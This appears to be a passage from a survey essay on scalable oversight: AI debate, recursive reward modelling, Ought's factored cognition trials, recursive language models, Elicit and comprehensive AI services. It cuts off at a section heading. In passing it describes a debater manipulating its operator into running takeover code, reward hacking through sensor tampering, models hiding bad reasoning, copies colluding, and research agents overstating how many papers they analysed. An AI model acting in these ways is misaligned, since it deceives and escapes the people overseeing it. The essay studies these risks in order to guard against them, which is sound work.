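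Even without training, a critic can help a weaker AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles and found a clear benefit in three. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the gain came from a single criticism, and further replies made no measurable difference. This doesn't quite fit the original theory, in which the power of debate comes from following an argument through many steps.

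The results with human judges are encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for one of the statements, did not help. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the subject, so debate can overcome some prejudice. But even after reading a debate, participants were only 7.6 percentage points more accurate than guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3% to 79.0%.

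### Recursive reward modelling

Debate gives the judge an opponent's criticism to work with. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests giving the judge assistants instead. The proposal builds on reward modelling, in which a person gives feedback on what an agent does, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well on the predicted feedback. This lets people train agents to do things that people could not do themselves, as long as they can recognise a good result.

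When the results are too complicated to judge, people can first train simpler agents to help. In *recursive* reward modelling, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the person evaluate agent Aₖ, which may then help evaluate the next one. Leike and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

The main example of recursive reward modelling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. It would take a person far too long to read a whole novel for every piece of feedback, so other agents summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. The person can therefore train these assistants by ordinary reward modelling, then use their reports to score the novel-writing agent.

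The list of tasks has to cover everything that matters. If nobody assigns an agent to look for plagiarism, the novelist may learn to copy an obscure book. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list and another point out what it leaves out. They leave open whether mistakes would accumulate from one agent to the next. A mistake could carry over, for example, if a person relied on the book-summarising model that mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal. That person could reward or punish the novelist for a scene that isn't in the book.

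A second example comes closer to AI systems doing research on AI safety. Leike and colleagues imagine one agent that carries out experiments and writes a research paper, and another that reviews whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper is clear, original and faithful to the results. They argue that judging research is often much easier than producing it, as peer review shows. Their example covers academic research in general, whereas OpenAI later planned to automate alignment research specifically. Peer review is also limited evidence for their claim, because reviewers miss mistakes that come to light only when others try to use the results. If a paper on how to control a much more capable system contained such a mistake, people might not get the chance to correct it after using the method.

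### A rival for the answerer, assistants for the judge

Debate keeps much of the oracle's design. In its basic form, the system only answers questions, each debate is a separate game, and a person decides who wins, although a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. Irving and colleagues also wanted statements to be short, because they doubted that a single short sentence could take control of a person's mind. This limit partly restores the narrow channel, but the complete answer can still be as long as a report. The debaters show the judge only the disputed parts of it.

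Debate gives up counterfactual scoring and has to make up for it with a rival who has a reason to expose manipulation. An oracle scored only on unread answers gains nothing by influencing its readers, but a debater is rewarded only for persuading the judge. *The “AI Debate” Debate* objects that either debater, Alice or Bob, could win by tricking the operator into running code that takes over the world and then declares that debater the winner. Bob could warn the operator about Alice's code, but he has the same incentive to offer his own.

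Leike and colleagues designed recursive reward modelling for agents that act, for example by using a mouse and keyboard or controlling a robot. Irving and colleagues would extend debate to such agents by holding one debate per action during training. Reward modelling instead has people judge outcomes, so an agent can be rewarded for an early step that helps only later, including steps in the multi-step cheating that MONA tries to prevent. Leike and colleagues recognised that some mistakes are too harmful to learn from by trial and error, such as emails that a personal assistant should never write. A person judging results can mark down such an email only after the agent has sent it.

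## Factored cognition: Ought's experiments with people who see only a piece

Iterated amplification assumes that a group of people, each working briefly on one part of a problem, can solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, began testing this assumption in 2018. It used the term *factored cognition* for solving a hard problem through many small tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the whole.

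Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the example of a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question about a branch of physics she has never heard of. That isn't long enough to learn the subject, but she might do much better with help from a tree of copies like HCH, in which each person can delegate up to 100 tasks. Ought wanted to know which tasks such a tree could and couldn't do.

### Small tasks without the big picture

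In factored cognition, someone helping with a physics problem should be able to do their part without seeing the problem, or even knowing that it is about physics. Companies also divide up work, but the people who design a car's engine know that they are working on a car, and they can talk to the people who design the steering.

Ought (2018) limited context because it wanted pieces that people could supervise without knowing the whole task. It also wanted data for training a model, and people can produce far more examples of ten-minute tasks than of ten-year projects.

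Ought tested people first, planning to automate their work later, because the language models of the time couldn't reason about open-ended questions. If capable people could not solve problems this way, there would be little reason to train a model to imitate them. But a failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because a few dozen volunteers are a poor substitute for a tree of thousands.

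In 2018 Ought released Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions and answers. It also released Patchwork, a simpler command-line program designed to let several people work together and to reuse their earlier answers. A programmer used Patchwork's successor to show that answering questions about two short expressions in a basic programming language was enough for the software to evaluate every other expression in that language. This confirmed that such a tree can run any program, but it did not show that people who each work for a few minutes can come up with the right program for a hard problem.

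### Reading questions in 90 seconds

In December 2018 Ought reported on seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually allowed 90 seconds for each piece of work. One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, about 12 times as long, so they finished only a few.

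Ought thought the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It found that the 90-second limit made people rush, and came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write instead, for example to 400 characters. It was hesitant to draw conclusions, but thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It suspected that these questions had not tested the hardest part of the problem.

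### Programming in relay

In Relay, Ought's other early trial, volunteers worked on a problem one after another instead of splitting it into a tree. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to add to a shared document and a shared program before somebody who had not seen the earlier work took over.

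The organisers published a fuller account in 2020. 103 programmers had signed up and spent about 48 hours on 40 puzzles, but solved only four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. According to Ought's first report, there were 281 turns, an average of seven turns, or about 70 minutes of work, per puzzle. Many relays may therefore have failed simply because they ran out of turns.

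The longest relay had 41 players. One wrong line of code was still there at the end because the program was too big for anyone to find the error in ten minutes. In other relays, players opened a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spent most of their turn reading it. Players made more progress when somebody left a clear next step that didn't depend on the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some learned to spend part of their turn preparing the problem for the next person.

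The organisers doubted that they had learned much about factored cognition from the trial. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, so splitting the work may not have been the reason a relay failed. Most players were new to the format, and players could not be sure that strangers' code was correct. The organisers could not tell how much the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software contributed to the failures, and they made no careful comparison with people working alone. Every player could also read the original puzzle and all the notes, so the relay limited players' time much more than the information they could see.

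### Splitting the check instead of the work

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the checking of finished answers. For example, a participant might decide which of two lists of the nouns in a sentence was better, instead of listing the nouns. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Experts or trained models can supply answers by whatever method works best. Training a model also requires a way to score its answers, which a record of people doing the task does not provide by itself.

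In the new trials, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review. Two experts could read the whole review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. One expert was honest and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each time, the experts gave rival answers, and another judge chose between those in the same way. Neither expert could misquote the review.

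By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. In one tree, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought then let the experts agree on a single branch to explore, which made the game more like a debate. It had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies they tried suited only music reviews or the rules of the game. Ought decided that its own staff should design the strategies.

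### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a study of how well this kind of checking separates true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that had to be clearly true or clearly false, meaning the expert was at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims supported by quotes from the review. A second expert chose quotes to undermine each step.

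The judges never saw the review, and each was shown one step of the argument at a time. Some read a subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others estimated the probability of the main claim, assuming that all its subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step. The method accepted a claim only if

min Qᵢ > t,

where Qᵢ is a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates for step i, the minimum is over all the steps, and t is a threshold. One weak step was therefore enough to reject the whole argument.

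Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. It tested each claim alone (depth 0), with quotes (depth 1), and with subclaims and quotes (depth 2). In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right.

| Depth | What supports the claim | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
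|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Quotes | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Subclaims and quotes | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Ought cared most about precision because it wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

These scores are inflated because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data. The best setting at depth 2 used roughly the most sceptical judge's estimate for each step and required it to be above 23%. Using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% would have reduced precision to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, and using the median and a threshold of 75% would have reduced them to 0.60 and 0.55. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

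The method was so sensitive to these settings because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read and usually gave even false claims an average probability above 50%.

The study did not establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1, although some judges at depth 2 had more text to work with. That comparison matters because amplification is supposed to become more powerful as the tree gets deeper. Ought's staff also wrote the claims knowing the study's aims, and chose ones that suited arguments of this size.

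### The high-school activists

One false claim that misled the judges was, in simplified form, that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotes from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these quotes could reasonably conclude that the activists are teenagers. In fact, the reviewer was mocking immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college.

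In the pattern Ought described, the quotes alone made the claim look more than 60% likely, but the quotes together with the whole review made it look less than 10% likely. The second expert had to correct the first impression with at most 200 characters of quotes, about 4% of a typical review. No short passage gave the characters' ages, and the rules did not let the expert explain that "kids" was an insult.

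A second tree failed because of missing evidence. Its main claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap, and the second expert could not quote evidence that the review didn't contain.

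Ought proposed letting experts explain their objections and building larger trees. Both changes might help with the activists, but they would also give each judge more to read or require more judges, and Ought had already found that trees grow too large to finish.

### Wentworth's objection

Ought later moved from these trials to building research tools, without settling the question. In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the experiments were never likely to succeed. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. His reason was that companies have a strong incentive to divide mental work well, yet anyone who has worked for one has seen them do it badly.

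One of his examples was a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. People have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to solve this problem.

A commenter who had worked on engineering projects agreed. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, the commenter wrote, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until they share much of their understanding. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software. The commenter thought that replacing the ten with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

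Defenders of factored cognition pointed to production lines and competitive markets, which split problems well, and to large companies, which must be working on problems that people can divide. Wentworth accepted such examples, but a plan to solve alignment this way has to work for every part of alignment, and a single part that nobody can split could defeat it.

Another defence was that copies of one AI system have an advantage over employees, because somebody can work out a careful way of cooperating once and every copy can follow it, while a company has to train each person separately. Wentworth found this argument persuasive, and wanted proposals to make it more central and researchers to test it on people.

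The two sides also disagreed about whether copies with the same aims would avoid the usual organisational problems. One commenter described a shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic, where people who trusted one another still spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They solved the problem by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The charge showed them how much their choices affected the others, which they had not known despite their trust. This suggests that copies of one person could still have trouble finding out what the other copies know.

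Wentworth treated the relay trial as confirmation of his view. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that somebody would eventually ignore them and solve the puzzle alone. But before anyone played, one of the defenders had guessed that, on one difficult puzzle, relay would take more than 50 times as long as working alone. Since both sides expected the result, it does little to decide between them.

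### A million small steps

Language models have since made it much cheaper to run large trees. In an early attempt in 2019, Ought trained GPT-2 to break factual questions into parts, look each part up on Google and combine the results. The system correctly answered about 30% of the questions in its test set. EleutherAI, an open research group, later got GPT-3 to do arithmetic tasks it otherwise couldn't by splitting them into parts.

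Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A separate call to a small language model chose each move. Each call included only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned its move and the resulting position.

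Even one error in 1,000 moves would produce over 1,000 errors in the full solution. The system therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing s moves without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, that chance is about 99.9%. The system also discarded any response that was unusually long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion. It solved the puzzle without a mistake.

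Voting helped because the errors were mostly independent. In a test on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never made an error on the same move. Judges in the film-review study, by contrast, often shared a mistaken impression, which more votes would not have corrected. Even in the puzzle, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The result shows that people can build a reliable process from unreliable steps if they already know what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, and a short description of the position contained everything else it needed. They say their experiment tested only whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they have the insight to make one. Early trials in which models also chose how to split up long multiplications were promising. The researchers leave open whether some important problems have no workable split, or none that anyone could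 find.

### Can a model find the split?

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide the work. Their system stores a long text outside the model, which at first receives little more than the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code to inspect parts of the text and send pieces to other model calls. This setup works much like the pointers in Ought's trees, which let a worker pass on a text without reading it.

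With GPT-5, calling other models helped most when an answer depended on nearly all of the text. In one test, the model had to compare almost every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could use code but not call other models, 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three. Code accounted for much of the improvement, but splitting the work added a good deal more.

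A test with GPT-5.2 on long chains of reasoning gave a less even result. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the model alone, by the recursive system, and by the same system with hints on how to split the problems.

| Subject | Model alone | Recursive system | Recursive system with hints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
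| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the system did much worse than the model alone until somebody told it how to divide the problem. The large gains in logic and chess may come as much from running code as from splitting problems. The mathematics result is more relevant to alignment research, where nobody can supply such hints in advance.

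Adding levels does not always help either. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the approach with two open models. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning, but a second level lowered it. Using the method on simple searches also reduced accuracy, and in one case the running time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, deeper trees helped GPT-5 on the list of pairs, but on another test a second level lowered the score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, from 48 to 26. They attributed the drop to the model's faulty code, which caused more failures when the helpers also had to write code.

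Models may be able to learn to split problems well. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 records of a larger model working recursively, and the small model's typical score on unrelated tasks rose by 28%. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models trained under a rule even closer to Ought's, in which the model reads only the current subproblem and passes back only its answer.

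These experiments address part of Wentworth's objection, since copies of a model can follow a good procedure a million times at little cost. They are less relevant to the engineer with the laser, because a model given only the laser to work on still has no basis for suggesting a software change unless whoever divided up the problem saw the connection.

### Separate pieces, for a different reason

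In factored cognition, each participant works on one question and ideally knows nothing about the others, much like an oracle answering questions in separate episodes. Ought separated its volunteers' work so that other people could check each piece and a model could learn from it. It wasn't worried that the volunteers would carry out a plan over many answers, which is what separate episodes were meant to stop an untrustworthy oracle from doing.

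Meyerson and colleagues return to the original purpose, arguing that a model with a narrow view of the world is easier to contain and audit, and that separate copies working on each step are less able to collude. But pieces that look harmless alone can be dangerous together, as with the two oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit message, and someone who checks only one piece will not see the combination.

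The experiments also use a narrow channel again, this time a limit of 400 or 650 characters. The limit was meant to make people split their work, but the activists example shows how a tight limit can keep out evidence spread across a whole review. The role of human decision changes the most. In the film-review study, people judged every step, but no judge read the whole argument, and a formula decided whether to accept the claim.

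## From human experiments to Elicit: Ought's research assistant

Ought ended its human experiments in late 2019 and began building a product. It never tried the larger trees it had proposed after the film-review study, so the experiments didn't show whether a tree can solve a problem that none of its members can solve alone.

Elicit started as a forecasting tool. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explained that many decisions depend on forecasts. For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising needs to estimate its revenue with and without the advertising. Forecasts about rare events depend on human judgement because there is too little data to train a statistical model. Ought thought human judgement was too expensive to use on a large scale.

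Forecasting was also a test of whether people could delegate thinking to machines. Ought doubted that imitation learning would take a model far beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning needs quick feedback, which a ten-year forecast cannot give. Ought therefore expected to need factored cognition, debate or some other unproven method as well.

The first version left most of the thinking to users, who could break a question into parts, attach notes and probabilities, and see the resulting distribution. In December 2020, six months after OpenAI released GPT-3, Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* offered forecasters new features for finding relevant publications and datasets. These features soon became the main product. Ought later said that for many questions the bottleneck was the research behind a good forecast, not the forecasting software.

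Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, described the change in a 2024 interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. People who signed up on an almost blank web page kept asking for help with literature reviews. She thought these sounded hard and did not want to work on them, but the demand was overwhelming.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, saw more continuity. He told Latent Space that if good enough models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments with models instead of people. Those experiments were meant to test whether hard problems can be split into small pieces. Elicit's popularity doesn't settle that, because researchers may find it useful either way. In a later discussion of the question, Byun, writing as jungofthewon, said people could endlessly trade examples for and against splitting problems. She was more interested in how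 the field could learn from results, for instance by having researchers register their predictions in advance.

### How early Elicit answered a question

In an essay written for the OECD in early 2022, Byun and Stuhlmüller used the question "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?" to show how Elicit worked.

1. Elicit searched a database of academic papers by meaning, so a relevant paper did not have to use the researcher's exact words.
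2. A language model read each abstract and wrote a one-sentence answer to the question.
3. For a yes-or-no question, GPT-3 also classified the abstract's answer as yes or no. Another model identified randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance.
4. Elicit extracted details such as who took part, what treatment they received and what the researchers measured. Users could add questions of their own.
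5. Users could open an answer to see which part of the paper it came from. They could also select useful papers, and Elicit would look through the papers those cited and later papers that cited them.

Finding papers and following citations was ordinary search, though faster than doing it by hand. Factored cognition's influence is clearest in the middle three steps, where models answered small questions about one abstract at a time. *The plan for Elicit*, which Ought published in 2022, counts about ten such subtasks. The software ran them in parallel except when one depended on the results of another.

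Ought's engineers had already decided how to divide the work for these models, whereas the volunteers in Ought's trees decided this themselves. In 2021 Ought tried a feature called composite tasks, in which GPT-3 suggested research questions and split them into subquestions. According to Byun, the feature didn't work and was rather overwhelming.

Ought still hoped to build deeper trees. Elicit might split the question of whether a study was double-blind into whether there was a placebo, whether participants knew who had received it, and whether the researchers knew. It could then split the first of these into whether each paragraph mentioned a placebo, which a person can check in seconds.

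Even on small questions, GPT-3 sometimes made claims that the abstract did not support, although it could have copied out the relevant sentence. Training it on examples of the task made its answers more relevant but at first made this problem worse. Better examples reduced the rate of misrepresentation to about 10%, which a reply under *The plan for Elicit* called "obviously still unacceptable". At that rate, if errors were independent, a page of eight summaries would have a 57% chance of containing at least one error. Elicit showed the source, but this helped only users who read it.

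### Rewarding the steps instead of the result

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made the general argument for this design in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts every part to improve the final result. In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly.

If someone asks whether iron supplements would help them, outcome training might reward an answer that users rate highly. Process training would reward a system for clarifying the question, finding suitable studies, discarding those with serious flaws and summarising the rest fairly. People already trust some complicated work because they understand how it is done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

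Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two main reasons for preferring process supervision. First, some tasks have no usable outcome data. Nobody can wait 30 years to score a forecast before training the next model, and they thought AI alignment research had the same problem. Second, training on outcome measures encourages reward hacking. A capable system might tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that produce its score. If people reward only sound steps, that particular incentive disappears. DeepMind's MONA experiments support the second reason, since judging each step in advance prevented cheating that ordinary training had encouraged.

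Splitting the work also limits how much a model can hide, because a model that reads a single paragraph and answers a short question has less opportunity to build up knowledge that its overseers lack. In a public Q&A in 2022, a reader asked Ought whether the parts might still be misaligned, or might together pursue something nobody intended. Ought replied that people could check that each small model was doing its job and then reason about how the parts fitted together. This reply addresses the worry about individual parts better than the worry about the whole system, and the second worry is close to Yudkowsky's objection to HCH.

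### Would anyone give up the better score?

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training a whole system at once can almost always improve its score on any one measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. But such training changes the parts to suit one another, so people can no longer understand them separately.

They hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by having one component examine proposed changes and reject any that improved the results but left another part without a clear role. A reader objected that the people running the system would have little reason to include this rule when under pressure to improve performance. The reader thought modular systems might survive instead because developers can spread the cost of training a general-purpose part over many products. Another commenter suggested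 that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome.

Since then, developers have mostly trained models on outcomes. Stuhlmüller described current models this way in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He believed that companies often grade finished reports against detailed criteria but seldom evaluate the process that produced them.

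He also described a recent test in which his team asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team then asked how many papers they had really analysed, the agents typically replied that they had not done all 100. The anecdote comes from someone selling an alternative, but it illustrates his original concern well, because somebody who read only the finished report might not have noticed that the analysis was incomplete.

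### Are the readable steps the real ones?

A model can write a sensible argument that it did not use to reach its answer. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that he did not know how far to trust models' written reasoning. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, pointed to research suggesting that training against bad reasoning can make a model conceal it without stopping the bad behaviour. Process supervision could have the same problem if it rewards a model for writing steps that look sound.

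Elicit's design avoids part of this problem. When separate model calls do the work and one receives only the output of another, people can see what information passed between them, but not how the model reached its answer within a call. Stuhlmüller therefore distinguished a model's account of its thinking from the record of what it did. For example, if the record shows that a model never opened a paper's methods section, people have reason to doubt its judgement of the methods.

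Even when the steps are genuine, there can be too many to check. Ought developed the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source Python library for building programs out of many language model calls and showing a trace of what they did. Ought's *Elicit* describes ICE alongside the *Factored Cognition Primer*, an online tutorial on solving complex problems by splitting them up.

In 2026, Byun said the project had taught them that going through a trace in order was often an inefficient way to find mistakes. It could be better to change an input and see whether the conclusion changed as expected, or to check whether conclusions contradicted one another. These checks don't require repeating the whole process, but they move some of the supervision back to the result.

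### From non-profit project to company

Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in early 2022 and about 10,000 that August. In September 2023 it became a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised $9 million and reported that more than 200,000 researchers used Elicit each month.

Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, and most of Ought's staff moved to the company (Ought, 2023). The independent board that approved the sale included Christiano. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if the investment paid off.

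By 2026 Elicit's work included systematic reviews, which try to find and assess all the research on a question. Elicit says a review can extract data from up to 40,000 papers and link each extraction to the relevant section. The company also offers research agents that choose their own steps, which gives the model some of the freedom it lacked in early Elicit. Each agent writes its plan in a small programming language designed by Elicit. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, which ensures that the chosen steps take place. The aim is to treat the 9,999th paper the same way as the fifth.

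### What it finds and what it misses

In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) report the most informative independent test of Elicit's search. In February and March 2025, they gave Elicit the questions from four published reviews. For each question, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, then screened them against the review's criteria. The table counts every eligible study that either Elicit or the original reviewers found.

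| Review topic | Eligible studies | Elicit included | Elicit's search missed | Elicit's screening rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 16 | 31 | 11 |
| Physical activity | 51 | 13 | 27 | 11 |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 | 21 | 8 |

On average, Elicit included 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original reviews. The comparison somewhat favours the original reviews, because it leaves out eligible studies that both methods missed. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed.

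Search accounted for 91 of Elicit's 125 omissions. Of those 91 studies, 76 were in the database that Elicit used, so the main fault was in how it chose the 500 papers. A sound process for reading papers cannot make up for a search that misses them. Screening also made mistakes, such as accepting nine studies published before 2015 in the physical activity review despite an explicit rule against them.

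About 42% of the papers Elicit included after screening were eligible, compared with 7.55% of the papers the original reviewers had to screen. Most of this apparent advantage comes from counting Elicit's results after screening, since only about 6% of the 2,000 papers it screened were eligible.

Elicit did better at extracting information from papers it already had. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared its extractions from 20 trials with summaries that people had checked. Only 4.3% of its extractions were different or wrong, but another 45.7% left out important information. Of the 20 extractions of treatment effects, 19 were incomplete. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025), a larger comparison covering 602 data points, found that Elicit was 81.4% accurate and human reviewers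 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The company's own results are much better. In May 2026, Prasad reported that Elicit found 95% of the relevant papers and extracted data with 96% accuracy across 994 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews in medicine. The independent tests do not contradict these results, because they used versions from 2024 and 2025. They are still a good reason to check the current version on a known set of papers before relying on it.

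### A research assistant and the oracle's safeguards

Elicit leaves room for human judgment by letting users overrule its screening and inspect its sources. In *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a 2026 review, one of three people checked each extraction. But Elicit now lets other AI agents call it directly, and an agent may use an answer before any person has read it.

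Elicit's limit on questions was always partial. In 2022 it worked best on empirical questions about the effect of one thing on another, which reflected its abilities more than any judgement about which questions were dangerous. It has since added web sources such as company filings. Elicit is not confined, because it needs outside information, and its long reports do not restrict its output to a narrow channel.

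Ought based its long-term case for safety on supervising the process, not on limiting the system to giving answers. When a reader asked why people could not simply build a very capable AI and use it only for advice, Ought replied that for such a system there was little difference between giving advice and taking action.

Elicit seems to have done little directly for alignment research. In early 2022 at least 8% of its users, about 120 people, had ties to effective altruism or the rationality community, where many people are interested in AI safety. Many of those users may not have worked on alignment. The product suited medical and social science better, since a paper about a possible flaw in an AI training method may have no participants, treatment or measured outcome to extract. Ought did show some interest in the field's particular needs, and the AI Alignment Forum lists *Prize for Alignment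 Research Tasks* among Ought's posts.

Ought also wanted Elicit to demonstrate a safer way to build AI systems that others would adopt because it worked well. Stuhlmüller saw a similar idea in a workflow feature that Anthropic had recently added, but by then Elicit was focusing on drug research. He still found models "surprisingly useless" for planning his own company's strategy, and thought an important reason was that such plans are hard to check. Many plans for aligning AI are also hard to check.

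## Comprehensive AI services: many bounded systems instead of one answerer

Early Elicit did one kind of job for its users and relied on narrower programs for searching, classifying and extracting. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could reach superhuman ability at every task through a similar collection of narrow systems. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

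A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In the model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general intelligence is the ability to produce a new service whenever somebody needs one, so no single system has to do everything. One service translates languages, another designs aircraft, and others develop and improve services like these. Each service is bounded, with limits on its scope, running time and computing power.

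Drexler's favourite example is translation. A perfect translator would need to know about sport, law, molecular biology and human motives. But its job would still be to turn one text into another, and the job would end when the translation was finished.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Drexler thought this could happen without the single self-rewriting agent that later writers mostly pictured. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can also automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as choosing training data, searching for better network designs and testing the results. Each improvement speeds up later work, so the technology as a whole improves itself without any one program having to rewrite itself.

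By 2019, programs were searching for better network designs and training methods. People still had to define what to search, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time.

People learn by doing, but AI developers can separate learning from doing. For example, a company can collect data from a fleet of self-driving cars, train a new version of the software centrally, test it and send it to every car. Each car then drives without rewriting its own software. A self-improving agent would have to do the research, the testing and the driving inside one opaque system. Drexler wrote that "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away", and argued that such an agent would be harder to build than services and would offer nothing they could not.

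### A hospital robot, from request to upgrade

Drexler described how services could share a design task. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines between wards.

1. A service discusses the request with the staff, and another turns the result into exact requirements, such as a delivery time and a minimum distance from patients.
2. Several design services propose robots. Simulations score each proposal against the requirements.
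3. Critics look for flaws. One finds that a robot with a flat battery could block a fire door.
4. A model of human approval predicts that patients would object to a robot entering their rooms at night, and refers the question to the hospital.
5. The hospital chooses among the remaining designs, which differ in cost and risk. Other services test the chosen robot before it goes into use.
6. Monitoring services report failures. The developers use these reports to train a better version.

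Unlike the identical helpers in HCH, these services have different training, information and aims. None of them has the job of getting its design adopted or improving itself.

### Four premises about safety

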